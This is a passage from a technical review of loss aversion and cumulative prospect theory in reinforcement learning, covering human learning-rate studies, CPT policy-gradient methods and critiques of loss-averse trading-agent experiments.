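How people learn from a result also depends on who made the choice. Lefebvre and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned more from good surprises than from bad ones when they chose for themselves, but not when a computer chose for them. Heart surgeons in another study learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but this pattern did not hold for their colleagues' successes and failures.

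People do not seem to set their learning rates to earn the most reward. In the experiments that Lefebvre and colleagues review, people's learning rates were similar whether rewards were rare or common. But people can adjust to other features of a task. In *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards*, Pulcu and Browning varied how informative wins and losses were, and participants learned more from whichever was more informative.

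This evidence doesn't refute loss aversion in choices between described gambles. Prospect theory describes how people value a possible loss before they choose, while a learning rate describes how much they learn from a result afterwards. Someone can refuse a bet for fear of losing and still learn little from losses. But the evidence gives a designer no reason to set α⁻ at 2.25 times α⁺ to imitate human learning.

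### Whether the positivity bias is real

Experimenters infer learning rates by fitting a model to people's choices, so a wrong assumption in the model can make a person appear biased when they are not.

A habit of repeating choices can be mistaken for unequal learning rates. After a disappointing result, a person who learns little from bad surprises will often choose the same option again, but so will a person who learns normally and tends to repeat recent choices. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* re-analysed the data of Palminteri and colleagues to separate the two. For the 20 people who saw only the result of the chosen option, the standard model gave a larger learning rate for good surprises than for bad ones (p = 0.03). Once the model included a gradually building tendency to repeat choices, the difference was no longer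 significant (p = 0.88). The best model overall included this tendency and a single learning rate. With so few people, a small positivity bias could have gone unnoticed.

*Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* also favours repetition as the simpler explanation. But Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025) point out in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* that a meta-analysis found evidence of both repetition and a positivity bias in human data. Most likely, the positivity bias exists but is smaller than studies without a repetition term suggest.

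Initial expectations can also distort the estimated learning rates. Most models use a fixed starting estimate, often halfway between the best and worst outcomes. Suppose a person expects to win 0, but the model starts at 0.5. If the person wins 1, their surprise is 1, but the model computes it as 0.5 and needs twice the learning rate to produce the same change. If the person wins 0, they are not surprised and change nothing, but the model computes a bad surprise of 0.5, so the fitted learning rate for bad surprises is zero. A pessimistic person thus looks like someone who learns only from good news.

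Ni, Sun and Li (2023), in *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry*, tested how initial expectations affect estimates of learning bias in two experiments, with 27 and 29 people in the analysis. Participants chose between options that could win points, lose points or, in the second experiment, do either. In the first experiment, learning rates for good and bad surprises did not differ significantly when the model used a fixed starting estimate. When the model instead estimated each person's initial expectation, the learning rate was higher for bad surprises in every condition of both experiments. This model also fitted the choices better. In simulated data with known learning rates, the model with the fixed start often got the direction of the bias wrong, while the other recovered it correctly.

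This is the best human evidence here for a loss-averse learning rule, but the fitted starting expectations were very low, at about 0.17 in the first experiment, where people could win 0 or 1. A low starting estimate makes whichever option is rewarded first look much better, so it also makes the model repeat choices. Ni and colleagues did not include a separate term for repetition, so part of what they measured as pessimism may be habit.

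A third possibility is that people are unbiased but learn more slowly as they gain experience. In *Bias or Optimality*, Godara (2025) simulated an ideal statistical learner that treats wins and misses equally. Its learning rate falls from 1/3 to about 1/27 after 24 observations. Early luck separates its estimates of the two options, and the later small updates keep them apart, so it seldom switches. The standard model has constant learning rates, so it can reproduce this infrequent switching only if those rates are unequal. Fitting that model to the ideal learner's choices therefore yielded learning rates that showed both a positivity bias and a confirmation bias.

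Godara then returned to the data of Palminteri and colleagues. The model with four learning rates fitted the choices most closely, but it has five parameters to the ideal learner's one. After a standard penalty for extra parameters, the ideal learner was the best model for most participants. Its average score was only slightly better than a simple confirmation model's (22.1 against 23.3, where lower is better), and the spread between people was about 12. Godara does not conclude that people are ideal learners, and suspects that a mixture of bias and falling learning rates may describe them better.

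Ideal learning cannot explain the bias toward positive feedback in at least one later experiment. *Disinformation elicits learning biases* (2026) had people learn from feedback sources that were 50%, 75% or 100% credible. Relative to how much they learned overall, participants learned more from positive feedback at every level of credibility, while ideal learners for that task would have learned more from negative feedback.

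Godara proposes a more direct test. When two options both pay half the time, an unbiased learner should end up valuing each near 0.5, while a biased learner's estimates should end up far apart. After the usual task, the experimenter trains the participant separately on a new option that pays, say, 65% of the time, then offers a choice between it and the participant's favourite of the original two. Someone who values the favourite at 0.5 should usually switch to the new option, while someone who values it at 0.8 should usually stay.

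## Applying prospect theory to the whole return

An agent that reacts to one surprise at a time cannot reproduce CPT's weights, because the weight of an outcome depends on its rank among all possible outcomes. A designer who wants the full theory can apply it to the return instead of to single steps. The agent then treats a whole run as one gamble and searches for the policy with the highest CPT value.

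### The CPT value of a return

Let X be the return of a run, which varies because the environment, and perhaps the agent, behaves randomly. Lepel and Barakat define its CPT value as

C(X) = ∫ w⁺(P(u⁺(X) > z)) dz − ∫ w⁻(P(u⁻(X) > z)) dz

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. The terms u⁺(X) and u⁻(X) are the perceived sizes of a gain and of a loss, taken from the usual value function, and each is zero when the return falls on the other side of the reference point. P(u⁺(X) > z) is the probability that the perceived gain exceeds z, and w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses. Without them each integral would be a plain average, because the average of a positive quantity equals the area under its probability of exceeding z.

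Suppose a policy has four possible returns and the reference point is 0. With the usual parameters, the calculation goes as follows.

| Return | Probability | Perceived value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 7.59 | 0.186 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.84 | 0.234 | 0.43 |
| −1 | 0.4 | −2.25 | 0.284 | −0.64 |
| −8 | 0.1 | −14.02 | 0.170 | −2.39 |

The expected return is +0.6, but the CPT value is about −1.2, so an agent would stay out if doing so gave a return of 0. Most of the difference comes from loss aversion. With λ = 1 and everything else unchanged, the CPT value would be about +0.5.

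### Why the Bellman equation fails

The Bellman equation works because we can average in stages, and because earlier rewards add the same amount to every continuation and so don't affect the choice between them.

With a curved value function, how much value a reward adds depends on the rewards before it. A reward of 4 adds 3.39 if the agent's running total is 0, but only 2.85 if the total is already 4. If the total is −4, the reward adds 7.62 because it cancels a loss.

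Probability weighting causes a separate problem. Suppose an agent wins 100 only if two draws, each with a 10% chance, both succeed. The overall chance is 1%, which gets a weight of 0.055. Weighting each draw separately gives 0.186 × 0.186 = 0.035. No single value for the state after a successful first draw gives the right answer when passed back to the start, because the correct weight depends on the probabilities of the whole run.

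### Remembering the running total

Suppose a run starts with a coin toss that wins or loses 4. The agent may then stop or take a second fair gamble of ±4. The environment's state is the same whether the first toss wins or loses. Without probability weighting, the final returns have these values.

| Total so far | Stop | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| +4 | 3.39 | 3.12 |
| −4 | −7.62 | −7.01 |

The agent should stop when it is ahead and gamble when it is behind. An unbiased agent would value both options equally, because the gamble is fair. A policy that depends only on the state must act the same way in both cases, and it does best by always gambling, which is worth −1.95 at the start of the run. A policy that also depends on the total so far reaches −1.81.

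Under plain expected utility, the best policy does not need the running total in two cases: when the value function is a straight line and when it is an exponential curve. Lepel and Barakat prove that the exponential case no longer holds under probability weighting. In their example, the first step pays 0 or 1 with equal odds, and the agent then chooses between a sure 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2. The weighting function multiplies the probability of the best 10% of outcomes by five. The best policy without memory gambles 40% of the time and has a CPT value of 0.616. A policy that gambles 40% of the time after a first reward of 1, and never after a 0, reaches 0.625.

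According to their Proposition 3, the agent needs to remember only the current state, the time step and the reward accumulated so far, provided that the state and action determine the reward. For any policy that uses the full history, we can calculate how often it takes each action at a given state, total and time, averaged over all the histories that lead there. A new policy that uses these averages as its action probabilities reaches every later combination of state, total and time with the same probability as the old one, so it has the same distribution of final totals. The CPT value depends only on that distribution, so it is also the same.

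The price is a larger problem. With 100 states, 50 possible totals and 20 time steps, the agent has 100,000 combinations to learn about.

If the designer leaves out probability weighting, the larger state also makes the Bellman equation hold again. At each step the agent receives the change in the value of its running total instead of the raw reward. When it is 4 behind, for example, winning 4 gives a reward of 7.62 and losing 4 gives −6.40. These rewards add up to the value of the final total, so ordinary Q-learning can find the best loss-averse policy. This method fails with probability weighting, because the weight of each final total still depends on the probabilities of all the others.

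### Plans the agent does not keep

The ±4 example assumed that the reference point stayed at 0 for the whole run. If the agent instead resets it to the current total after the first toss, a second gamble of ±4 has a value of ½ × 3.39 − ½ × 7.62 = −2.12, and stopping has a value of 0. The agent therefore stops even after a loss, although it had planned at the start to gamble again in that case. Measured from the original reference point of 0, tossing once and stopping is worth −2.12, while the plan was worth −1.81.

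Probability weighting can make an agent abandon its plan even if the reference point never moves. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of reaching a room where it can choose between a sure 20 and a 10% chance of 100. Before the run, the options are a 10% chance of 20, with a CPT value of 2.60, and a 1% chance of 100, with a CPT value of 3.18, so the agent plans to gamble. Once it is in the room, the sure 20 has a value of 13.96 and the gamble 10.72, so it takes the 20. An unbiased agent prefers the 20 at both points.

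The conflict between the original plan and the agent's later preferences comes from the probability weights, so keeping the running total in the state does not remove it. The designer has to choose whether the agent follows the plan that was best at the start or decides afresh as it goes. Maximising the CPT value of the return means following the original plan, including choices that the agent would reject by the time it had to make them.

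### When tossing a coin is strictly best

An unbiased agent in an MDP never needs to randomise, since mixing two actions gives a mixture of their expected returns. A CPT agent may need to. Lepel and Barakat give an example in which action A pays 1 and action B pays 0 or 1.5 with equal odds. Perceived gains equal actual gains, but probabilities pass through the weighting function

w(x) = 5x, if x is at most 0.1

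w(x) = 0.5 + (5/9) × (x − 0.1), if x is larger

Always choosing A has a CPT value of 1, and always choosing B has a value of 13/12, or about 1.08. Choosing B one time in five gives 43/36, or about 1.19. The agent then receives 1.5 10% of the time, and the weighting function raises this probability to 50%. It receives nothing another 10% of the time, but that only lowers the weight on getting at least 1 from 1 to 0.94. If the agent chose B more often, each further increase in the probability of 1.5 would add much less weight.

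This weighting function is extreme. Under Tversky and Kahneman's formula, the same agent takes A, because a 90% chance of at least 1 has a weight of only 0.71. But their formula also favours randomising if neither option is certain. A 50% chance of 10 has a CPT value of 3.19 and a 5% chance of 40 has a value of 3.38, while tossing a coin to choose between them has a value of 3.97. The unbiased agent would take the 50% chance of 10 every time.

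The agent benefits from choosing at random only because the CPT value counts its random choices as part of the gamble. Luo and Delage's expectile agent took an ordinary average over its random choices, so it could not benefit from them in this way.

### Sorted samples and random nudges

Without a Bellman equation, an agent has to learn from complete runs. *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth, Jie and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first algorithm for this. Its inner part estimates the CPT value of a policy, and its outer part improves the policy.

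To estimate the CPT value, the algorithm runs the policy n times, sorts the returns, and gives each one a weight that depends on its rank. An ordinary average would give each return a weight of 1/n. With ten runs that all end in gains, the best return gets a weight of w⁺(0.1) = 0.186, the next gets w⁺(0.2) − w⁺(0.1) = 0.074, and the third gets 0.058. The algorithm weights losses the same way, starting from the worst one.

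The estimate can take many runs because the weighting function is steep near 0 and 1. If the slope is bounded, keeping the error within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² runs, as with an ordinary average. The slope of Tversky and Kahneman's function is unbounded. It behaves like p^0.61 near zero for gains, so guaranteeing the same error takes on the order of 1/ε^(2/0.61) runs, or roughly 1/ε^3.3. Halving the error can therefore take almost ten times as many runs, rather than four times as many. Jie, Prashanth and colleagues prove in *Stochastic optimization in a cumulative prospect theory framework*, the extended version of the paper, that no estimator can improve on this rate in the worst case.

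To improve the policy, the algorithm nudges all the parameters at once, each up or down at random, and estimates the CPT value. It then does the same with the opposite nudges and moves the parameters towards the better side. Suppose a policy has two parameters, both 1, and the estimated CPT values are −3 at (1.1, 0.9) and −4 at (0.9, 1.1). Dividing the difference of 1 by the change in each parameter, +0.2 for the first and −0.2 for the second, gives slopes of +5 and −5. Each step takes two batches of runs, however many parameters there are, but each slope is noisy because it includes the effects of the other nudges.

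Estimates from a limited number of runs are also biased, and dividing by a small nudge magnifies the bias. The proof of convergence therefore requires the number of runs to grow as the nudges shrink. The proof guarantees only that the parameters approach points where the gradient is zero, or where the limits on the parameters block further improvement.

### Traffic lights that minimise annoyance

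Prashanth and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated traffic lights. The agent observed each lane's queue, the time since each lane had turned red and the drivers' delays, and chose which lights to turn green. The reference point was the delay on the same route under fixed-schedule lights, so a shorter delay counted as a gain. They trained three controllers for 200 iterations each, one on the average delay, one on the prospect-theory value function without probability weighting, and one on the full CPT value with λ = 2.25. They then ran each controller 100 times and scored all the runs by CPT value.

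In a talk with the same title as the paper, Prashanth (2016) showed the spread of the scores. The most common score was around −236 for the controller trained on average delay, around −101 for the one without probability weighting, and around +27 for the CPT controller. The lights on a fixed schedule scored −46.14.

A reviewer for ICML, which published the paper, called this ranking unsurprising because the other two controllers were trained for different objectives. It is more surprising that two of the trained controllers did worse than a fixed schedule. Training on average delay may have produced a few very long delays, which the CPT score penalizes, or 200 iterations may have been too few. The CPT scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, or whether drivers waited less under the CPT controller.

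### A policy gradient for the CPT value

Another ICML reviewer complained that the method ignored the sequential structure of reinforcement learning. Random nudging would work equally well for any system with adjustable parameters and a noisy output. Lepel and Barakat use more information about the agent, namely which actions it took in each run and how probable they were under its policy.

They start from an ordinary policy-gradient method, which plays a batch of runs and then makes the actions in each run more probable in proportion to the run's return. Their theorem shows that the same recipe works for the CPT value if a different number replaces the return R:

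gradient = average of [ φ(R) × sum over steps of ∇ log π(action | history) ]

φ(R) = ∫ w⁺′(P(u⁺ > z)) dz − ∫ w⁻′(P(u⁻ > z)) dz

The first integral runs from 0 to the run's perceived gain, and the second from 0 to its perceived loss. Here w′ is the slope of a weighting function, P(u⁺ > z) is the probability that a run under the current policy has a perceived gain above z, and π is the probability the policy gives to an action. The number φ(R) measures how much the CPT value would change if runs with this return became slightly more frequent. For an unbiased agent, φ(R) equals R.

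For example, an agent might choose between a sure 1 and an even chance of 0 or 1.5. When it gambles less than 20% of the time, a return of 1.5 lies in the steep part of the weighting function and has φ = 3.06, while a return of 1 has φ = 0.56 and a return of 0 has φ = 0. The gamble's average φ is 1.53, compared with 0.56 for the safe action, so the gradient makes the gamble more probable. Above 20%, φ for a return of 1.5 drops to 0.83, the gamble's average drops to 0.42, and the gradient makes the gamble less probable. The policy therefore moves toward gambling 20% of the time, which is the best mixture.

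The probabilities inside φ are unknown, so the agent estimates them from sampled runs. It sorts the perceived gains and losses of these runs and counts how many exceed each value. It then adds up the gaps between neighbouring values, each multiplied by the slope of the weighting function at the estimated probability. Apart from the sorting, the method takes about as much computation as an ordinary policy gradient.

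To get a gradient estimate with an error of at most ε, the agent needs on the order of 1/ε² runs. This number grows only logarithmically with the number of policy parameters, whereas with random nudging it grows proportionally. The guarantee does not cover Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function, because the function's slope is infinite at 0 and 1. Lepel and Barakat suggest using only the middle part of the curve, say from 1% to 99%, and stretching it to cover the full range.

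The guarantee for the final policy is weaker. If the batches keep growing, the parameters approach the set of stationary points, where the gradient is zero. Getting the gradient below ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ runs in total, so halving ε requires 16 times as many. A stationary point may be the best policy, but it may also be a local peak or a saddle point. The curved value function and the distorted probabilities both make local peaks and saddle points more likely than in ordinary reinforcement learning.

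In one of Lepel and Barakat's experiments, a car crossed a grid of roads where the central roads were faster but could jam. The best route for an unbiased agent was also a local optimum for the risk-averse one. It was easy to find by chance because it was shorter, and the algorithm sometimes got stuck on it. Lepel and Barakat added a bonus for random behaviour, which they reduced over time, and on the larger grid they also began by training the agent without any bias for a few steps.

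### What the simulated agents did

The clearest of Lepel and Barakat's simulations gives the agent two choices. The first is between a sure gain of 2 and an even chance of gaining 5 or nothing. The second is between a sure loss of 2 and an even chance of losing 5 or nothing. The CPT agent, with an exponent of 0.6 and a λ of 2.5, took the sure gain but gambled on the losses, the pattern Kahneman and Tversky described in people. An unbiased agent gambled on the gains and took the sure loss. An agent with an exponential value function, a standard way of making agents risk-averse, took the sure option both times.

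The curvature of the value function is enough to produce this pattern, since 2^0.6 = 1.52 while half of 5^0.6 is 1.31. Loss aversion did not cause it, because λ changes no choice when the payoffs are all gains or all losses. The CPT agent earned about 0.5 less per choice than the unbiased agent in both tasks, so the result matters for imitating people but not for earning reward.

The comparison with random nudging used square grids with sides of 3, 5 and 9 cells. Each step reduced the return by 1/n on a grid with side n. The exits lay along a diagonal and gave the same average reward but with different amounts of risk, and the safest was in the middle. Lepel and Barakat tuned the step sizes of both methods and ran each ten times. Random nudging performed worse as the grid grew, while the policy gradient continued to perform well. The theory predicts this, since a table with one parameter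 per cell and action grows from 36 entries on the smallest grid to 324 on the largest.

They also trained the algorithm on the choice between 1 and an even chance of 0 or 1.5, with 100 training runs for each batch size. The policy approached the correct mixture, and the error shrank roughly with the square root of the batch size. Agents trained with small batches gambled too often. Batches of 5 to 32 runs were still enough for competitive results in most of the experiments.

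Some of the other demonstrations are weaker evidence about CPT than they appear. On a 5 × 5 grid, one cell gave a reward of 1,000,000 with a probability of 1% and −1,000 otherwise. The CPT agent headed for it more often than an agent with an exponential value function did, which fits the overweighting of rare gains. But the cell's average reward was about 9,000, so an unbiased agent would have a reason to go there too. In a trading experiment on Bitcoin prices, CPT returns were higher with lower reference points. This follows from the definition, because a lower reference point turns more outcomes into gains, and does not mean that the agent traded better.

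In an experiment by Lepel and Barakat, an agent bought and sold electricity over 24 hours for a house with solar panels and a battery. They trained it with three weighting functions and compared the returns over 10,000 runs of each resulting policy. The risk-seeking policy sold heavily when prices peaked at around four in the afternoon and sometimes had to buy power back later. It did best in good runs. The risk-averse policy kept the battery charged into the evening and did best in bad runs. The policy trained without distortion had the highest average return, as expected if training worked.

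### Applying CPT afresh at each step

Nothing in prospect theory says that people add up their rewards before they judge them. One of the reviewers for ICML asked what justified applying CPT to the return, since a policy produces a sequence of rewards and people's preferences over sequences can change with time. Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, apply it at every step instead. They write their method in terms of costs, but for rewards the idea is

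Q(s, a) = CPT value of [ reward + γ × value of the next state ]

This version replaces the average in the Bellman equation with a CPT value. It restores most of the properties that the whole-return version lost. The agent can learn from single steps without tracking the running total of rewards. It also keeps to its plans, because the value it gives a later state now is the value it will use when it gets there.

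In exchange, the agent no longer maximises the CPT value of the return, because the curve and the weights now apply again at every step. A prize of 100 that requires winning two 10% draws has a CPT value of 3.18 when evaluated as a whole return, but 1.50 when evaluated step by step without discounting. Even certain rewards can shrink with distance. After ten applications of the 0.88 exponent, a sure 100 is worth 3.6, while a sure 1 is still worth 1. The agent's choices also no longer depend on earlier wins and losses, as they did in the ±4 example. Every step starts again from a reference of zero, so the agent refuses the second gamble whether it is ahead or behind.

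Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove that the estimates for a given policy converge to a unique solution. They assume the usual conditions on learning rates, bounded costs and repeated visits, plus value functions that are invertible and differentiable with slopes that never increase. These conditions on the value function are not enough, because a straight line with a slope of 2.25 meets them but makes the estimates diverge at γ = 0.9, as in the earlier example where the agent multiplied later losses. The argument also needs roughly the same limit as in that example, with the steepest slope of the value function in place of λ.

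Their experiments stay within that limit because they contain no loss aversion. Gains and losses have the same curve, |x|^0.88, with no multiplier on losses. All costs are at least 1, so the relevant slope never exceeds 0.88 and every outcome falls on the same side of the reference point. The experiments keep only prospect theory's curve and its overweighting of rare events.

One of their algorithms is a version of SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that values the next state by what the current policy would do there. For each update, it tries the same action from the same state many times, sorts the results and computes their CPT value. This is easy in a simulator, but a robot or a trader usually cannot return to the same state. They also tested an actor-critic version, which learns the policy and the values separately.

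The agents had to cross a grid to reach a goal. Each move went in the intended direction 90% of the time. The penalty was 1 for an ordinary cell and 10, 20, 30 and 40 for the four obstacles. The number of times the agents entered the obstacles per run was measured over 100 test runs.

| Cost of the obstacle | Q-learning | Actor-critic with CPT | SARSA with CPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.82 | 1.87 | 0.01 |
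| 20 | 2.81 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 4.55 | 1.42 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The CPT agents also had lower total costs than Q-learning in most runs. However, an unbiased agent that has learned this task has no reason to make 30 visits in a run to a cell with ten times the cost of its neighbours. The Q-learning agent had most likely not finished learning, so the comparison cannot show that the bias helped. Ramasubramanian and colleagues say the CPT agents behave more like a human would on the grid, but they did not compare the agents' choices with human choices.

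## Loss-averse trading agents

Trading seems a natural use for a loss-averse agent because every step brings a gain or loss of money. He tested a trading agent that multiplies negative rewards by λ, expecting biased traders to act more like people and earn better risk-adjusted returns. The experiments mostly did not show these benefits, and He presents them as a negative result.

### Two hundred simulated prices

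The market has one asset. Its price starts at 100 and changes each day by a random amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, for 200 days. The agent uses tabular Q-learning. It observes only which of 5 to 20 price bands contains the current price, and it can buy, sell or hold. Its reward, before the loss multiplier, is the change in the total value of its cash and holdings. Although the abstract mentions real-world trading environments, all the experiments use simulated prices.

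He also models overconfidence, by making the agent explore less after good results:

exploration rate = base rate × e^(−β × recent average reward), if that average is positive

With a base rate of 10% and β = 1, a recent average of +1 per step cuts exploration to 3.7%. After a losing spell, the rate goes back to 10%. The paper gives no results for this rule.

The main experiment compared λ = 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 over 50 passes through the data, measuring cumulative return and the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its standard deviation. The values 1.5 and 2 gave no consistent improvement over 1, and at 2.5 and 3 the cumulative return fell faster. No configuration was reliably profitable. No discount factor or set of starting estimates was clearly best either.

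### Why these prices cannot settle the question

In a random walk, the next price change has a mean of zero whatever happened before. The agent chooses its holding before it sees the change, so its expected profit is zero at every step under every policy. The choice of λ therefore could not have affected the average profit to be expected on new prices.

He's agents, however, seem to have trained on a single price series. One fixed random seed generated the data, and the paper describes no separate test series. An agent that sees the same 200 prices 50 times can learn, for example, that the price happened to rise most times it entered a certain band. Buying in that band is profitable on this series but has no value on a new one.

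The bands also leak information about the future. He spaces their edges between the lowest and highest prices of the whole series, so the price can leave the lowest band only upwards. The last edge is the highest price itself, so an agent in the top state is at the peak, which no real trader would know.

The agents could therefore have profited by memorisation, but they mostly didn't. One likely reason is that the table doesn't record how much the agent owns. If the price rises by 1, holding earns 10 points for an agent with ten units and nothing for an agent with none, yet both results go into the same entry. The problem is then no longer an MDP over the price bands, and the same difficulty arose with the moving reference points that the agent could not observe.

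An agent that knew its holdings and learned perfectly on fresh prices would still hold no position at any λ above 1, so its cumulative return would stay at zero. The price falls by 0.4 a day on average, counting each rise as zero. At λ = 2.25, the extra penalty is 1.25 per point lost, so holding one unit of the asset adds an average penalty of 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5 per day. Betting on a fall adds the same penalty.

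A well-trained cautious agent would thus not produce a return that falls faster as λ rises. The agents may have failed to learn, or all may have suffered from the same unlucky series. One unit held for 200 days gains or loses about 14 points by chance alone. The scoring could also explain the result, because He's formula adds up the rewards without specifying whether they are the original or the multiplied ones. If they are the multiplied ones, an agent that held one unit throughout would score on average 0 at λ = 1, −80 at λ = 2 and −160 at λ = 3, even though its trades were identical.

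The same doubt applies to the most positive result. Agents that started with 5 or 10 units did much better than agents that started with none, which He attributes to the earlier feedback they received. But holding five units earns five times the overall price change without any learning, so a single price series that happened to rise would be enough to produce this gap.

### The formula for the best λ

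He's convergence theorem assumes deterministic transitions, a condition it doesn't need and that would exclude the paper's own random market. The missing holdings are a more serious gap between the theorem and the experiment.

He also derives the λ that maximises expected utility:

λ* = 1 + 2α × E[r | r < 0] / E[r² | r < 0]

Here α measures dislike of risk, and the two averages cover only the losing steps. The average loss is negative and everything else in the fraction is positive, so λ* is always below 1. For one unit of He's asset, the average loss is −0.8 and the average squared loss is 1. With α = 0.1, the best λ would be 0.84, so losses would count for less than gains.

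The formula also doesn't follow from the expression that He maximises. Setting that expression's derivative to zero puts 2α in the denominator and makes the best λ −3, which would reward the agent for losing money. Both versions fail because they keep the policy fixed and change only the scale that scores its outcomes, so the score rises as losses count for less. As He points out, λ changes the policy too, but the fuller version still scores each policy with its own λ. A designer should instead pick the λ whose policy earns the most on one fixed scale.

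### Biased investors in a market that can be learned

Liu, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024), in *Limited or Biased*, trained their agents in ABIDES-Gym, a simulator that matches buy and sell orders as a stock exchange does. The other participants were two traders with noisy estimates of the asset's underlying value, two who followed trends, twenty who traded at random, and a market maker, who constantly offers to buy and to sell. The underlying value kept returning to its average, so an agent could learn to make money. Each agent could place one small order every minute of a 390-minute day, and it observed its cash and holdings.

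Liu and colleagues modelled each bias as a change to one part of the Bellman equation or the choice rule and tested each type of investor on 100 simulated days.

| Investor | Change to the agent | Mean daily profit (cents) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | none | 1,060 | 1,836 |
| Slightly noisy | softmax choice | 1,056 | 1,928 |
| Random | ignores its value estimates | 30 | 2,711 |
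| Short-sighted | γ = 0 | 163 | 868 |
| Pessimistic | bad next states seem likelier | 174 | 562 |
| Optimistic | good next states seem likelier | 455 | 5,488 |
| Prospect-biased | distorted rewards and probabilities | 117 | 3,740 |

The prospect-biased investor earned 943 cents a day less than the unbiased one. The standard error of that difference is about 417 cents, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain. The standard error accounts only for variation between trading days, because Liu and colleagues do not report repeated training runs.

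The gap is weak evidence about loss aversion in particular, because this investor differs from the unbiased one in several ways at once. Its reward for a gain of r is log(1 + r), and for a loss it is −2.5 × log(1 + |r|). This curve is far flatter than Tversky and Kahneman's. If rewards are in cents, the agent accepts an even chance of losing 100 cents only when the prize is above roughly 102,000 cents. Under Tversky and Kahneman's value function, the same bet needs a prize of about 250 cents. The penalty also grows very slowly as a loss gets larger. Losing 1,000 cents in one minute lowers the agent's reward by 17 points, while losing 100 cents in each of ten minutes lowers it by 115.

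The profits fit this pattern of avoiding small losses and tolerating large ones. The prospect-biased investor never gained more than 3,000 cents in a day, but it lost around 10,000 on a substantial number of days. On a test day when the price fell throughout, the unbiased investor stopped adding to its holdings, while the prospect-biased one bought more after a drop. This purchase briefly earned it a profit when the price bounced, but also exposed it to more risk.

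Liu and colleagues' probability weighting distorts the probability of each next state separately, so the weights need not add up to 1. Ten equally likely next states get a weight of 0.179 each, or 1.79 in total. The agent then inflates the value of the future at each such step, even when all ten states are equally good. CPT's cumulative weights avoid this when all outcomes are gains, because they then add up to 1.

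When ten prospect-biased investors joined the market, they placed orders close to the middle price, which narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices and increased trading volume. But prices then reflected the underlying value less well.

### Real prices

An agent with a loss-aversion coefficient of λ = 2.25 and a daily reward would refuse to buy almost any real asset. If price changes follow a normal distribution, the agent buys only when the average daily gain exceeds 0.32 standard deviations, which is an annual Sharpe ratio of about 5. Broad share indices have achieved far less. The threshold falls to 1.1 with monthly rewards and 0.32 with yearly ones. Testing the daily-reward agent on daily prices therefore mostly measures whether cash beat the market in that period.

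*Agentic Finance* tested agents with different psychological profiles on ARKK, a fund that invests in technology companies. The test used prices from September 2022 to December 2025, which the agents had not seen in training. The bearish agents, which had higher loss aversion, did worse than the others, and buying and holding the fund ended with the highest value. Because holding did best over this period, any agent that held less of the fund would have fallen behind. The bearish agents were presumably also more pessimistic about prices, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of loss aversion (λ).

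Other recent work penalises downside risk without using λ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) repeatedly trained agents on ten years of US share prices and tested them on the following year, starting in 2000. It compared a plain return reward with one that penalises downside deviation, under two standard algorithms, PPO and DDPG. The penalty lowered PPO's Sharpe ratio from 0.94 to 0.85 and raised DDPG's from 0.42 to 0.62, but the choice of algorithm mattered more. Even with 25 years of returns, each ratio has a standard error of about 0.2, so neither of the penalty's effects is convincing.

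*Portfolio Optimization under Recursive Utility via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates future value using a certainty equivalent that penalises bad outcomes. On test data, its PPO agent reached a Sharpe ratio of 2.07, against 1.43 for an agent with a reward based on mean and variance. Splitting the money equally between the assets did better, at 2.3 to 2.7. Each comparison comes from a single trial.

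Some trading rewards penalise mistakes unequally but are not loss-averse. *Trading-R1* (2025) trains a language model to recommend trades, with a reward of 1 for a correct recommendation. The penalty is 2.25 for recommending a strong buy when the right answer is a strong sell, and 2 for the opposite mistake. If those are the only two possibilities, the model should recommend a buy once it is 52% sure that buying is right, compared with 50% under equal penalties. The reward also penalises recommending a hold when the right answer was to buy or sell, whereas a loss-averse agent tends to stay out of the market.

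If an agent measures gains and losses from its purchase price, loss aversion affects when it sells. *Reinforcement Learning for Speculative Trading under Exploratory Framework* (2026) studies a trader with prospect-theory preferences whose price signal tends to return to its average. The more the trader paid, the higher the price it waits for before selling. An unbiased agent would ignore the purchase price, because it has no bearing on future prices.

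### What a fair test requires

An experimenter should check that the market contains something to learn and that the agent can learn it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Trading, from Scratch*, quantjourney first trained a Q-learning agent on artificial prices that returned to their average, and it found a profitable policy. quantjourney then used the same method to train ten agents on real Bitcoin prices. On unseen data, nine never traded and the tenth lost 5.7%. Since the method had worked on the artificial prices, a reasonable reading is that trading costs left no trades worth making. An agent can therefore avoid trading without being loss-averse.

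Ideally the experimenter also knows the best policy exactly, as in the mathematically solved broker–trader game of *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026). He's market would meet this condition if the price rose by 0.2 a day on average. The best policy limited to one unit would then be to hold it, for an average profit of 40 points over 200 days. A perfectly trained agent with λ = 2.25 would still stay out, and the experiment would show how much profit it gives up by being cautious.

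Experiments in that market can only show the bias doing harm, because a fully trained biased agent cannot beat the unbiased optimum. To test whether the bias can help, the experimenter could train both agents on very little data, or leave trading fees out of the training reward but include them in the final score. A loss-averse agent that trades less might then score higher. The comparison should also include an unbiased agent trained with fees in its reward, since that is the obvious alternative.

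Besides equal tuning and a score in undistorted money, a fair test needs agents that differ only in λ and face the same fresh price series, so that much of the luck cancels out. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) warns that trading agents can exploit shortcuts in a simulator, such as rewards scaled with future data, and He's price bands are one such shortcut. The review also recommends comparing crypto agents with cash and with a fixed investment of equal volatility. If a market falls by 20%, an agent that keeps half its money in cash loses only 10%, but so does an investor who puts half in cash and makes no further trades.

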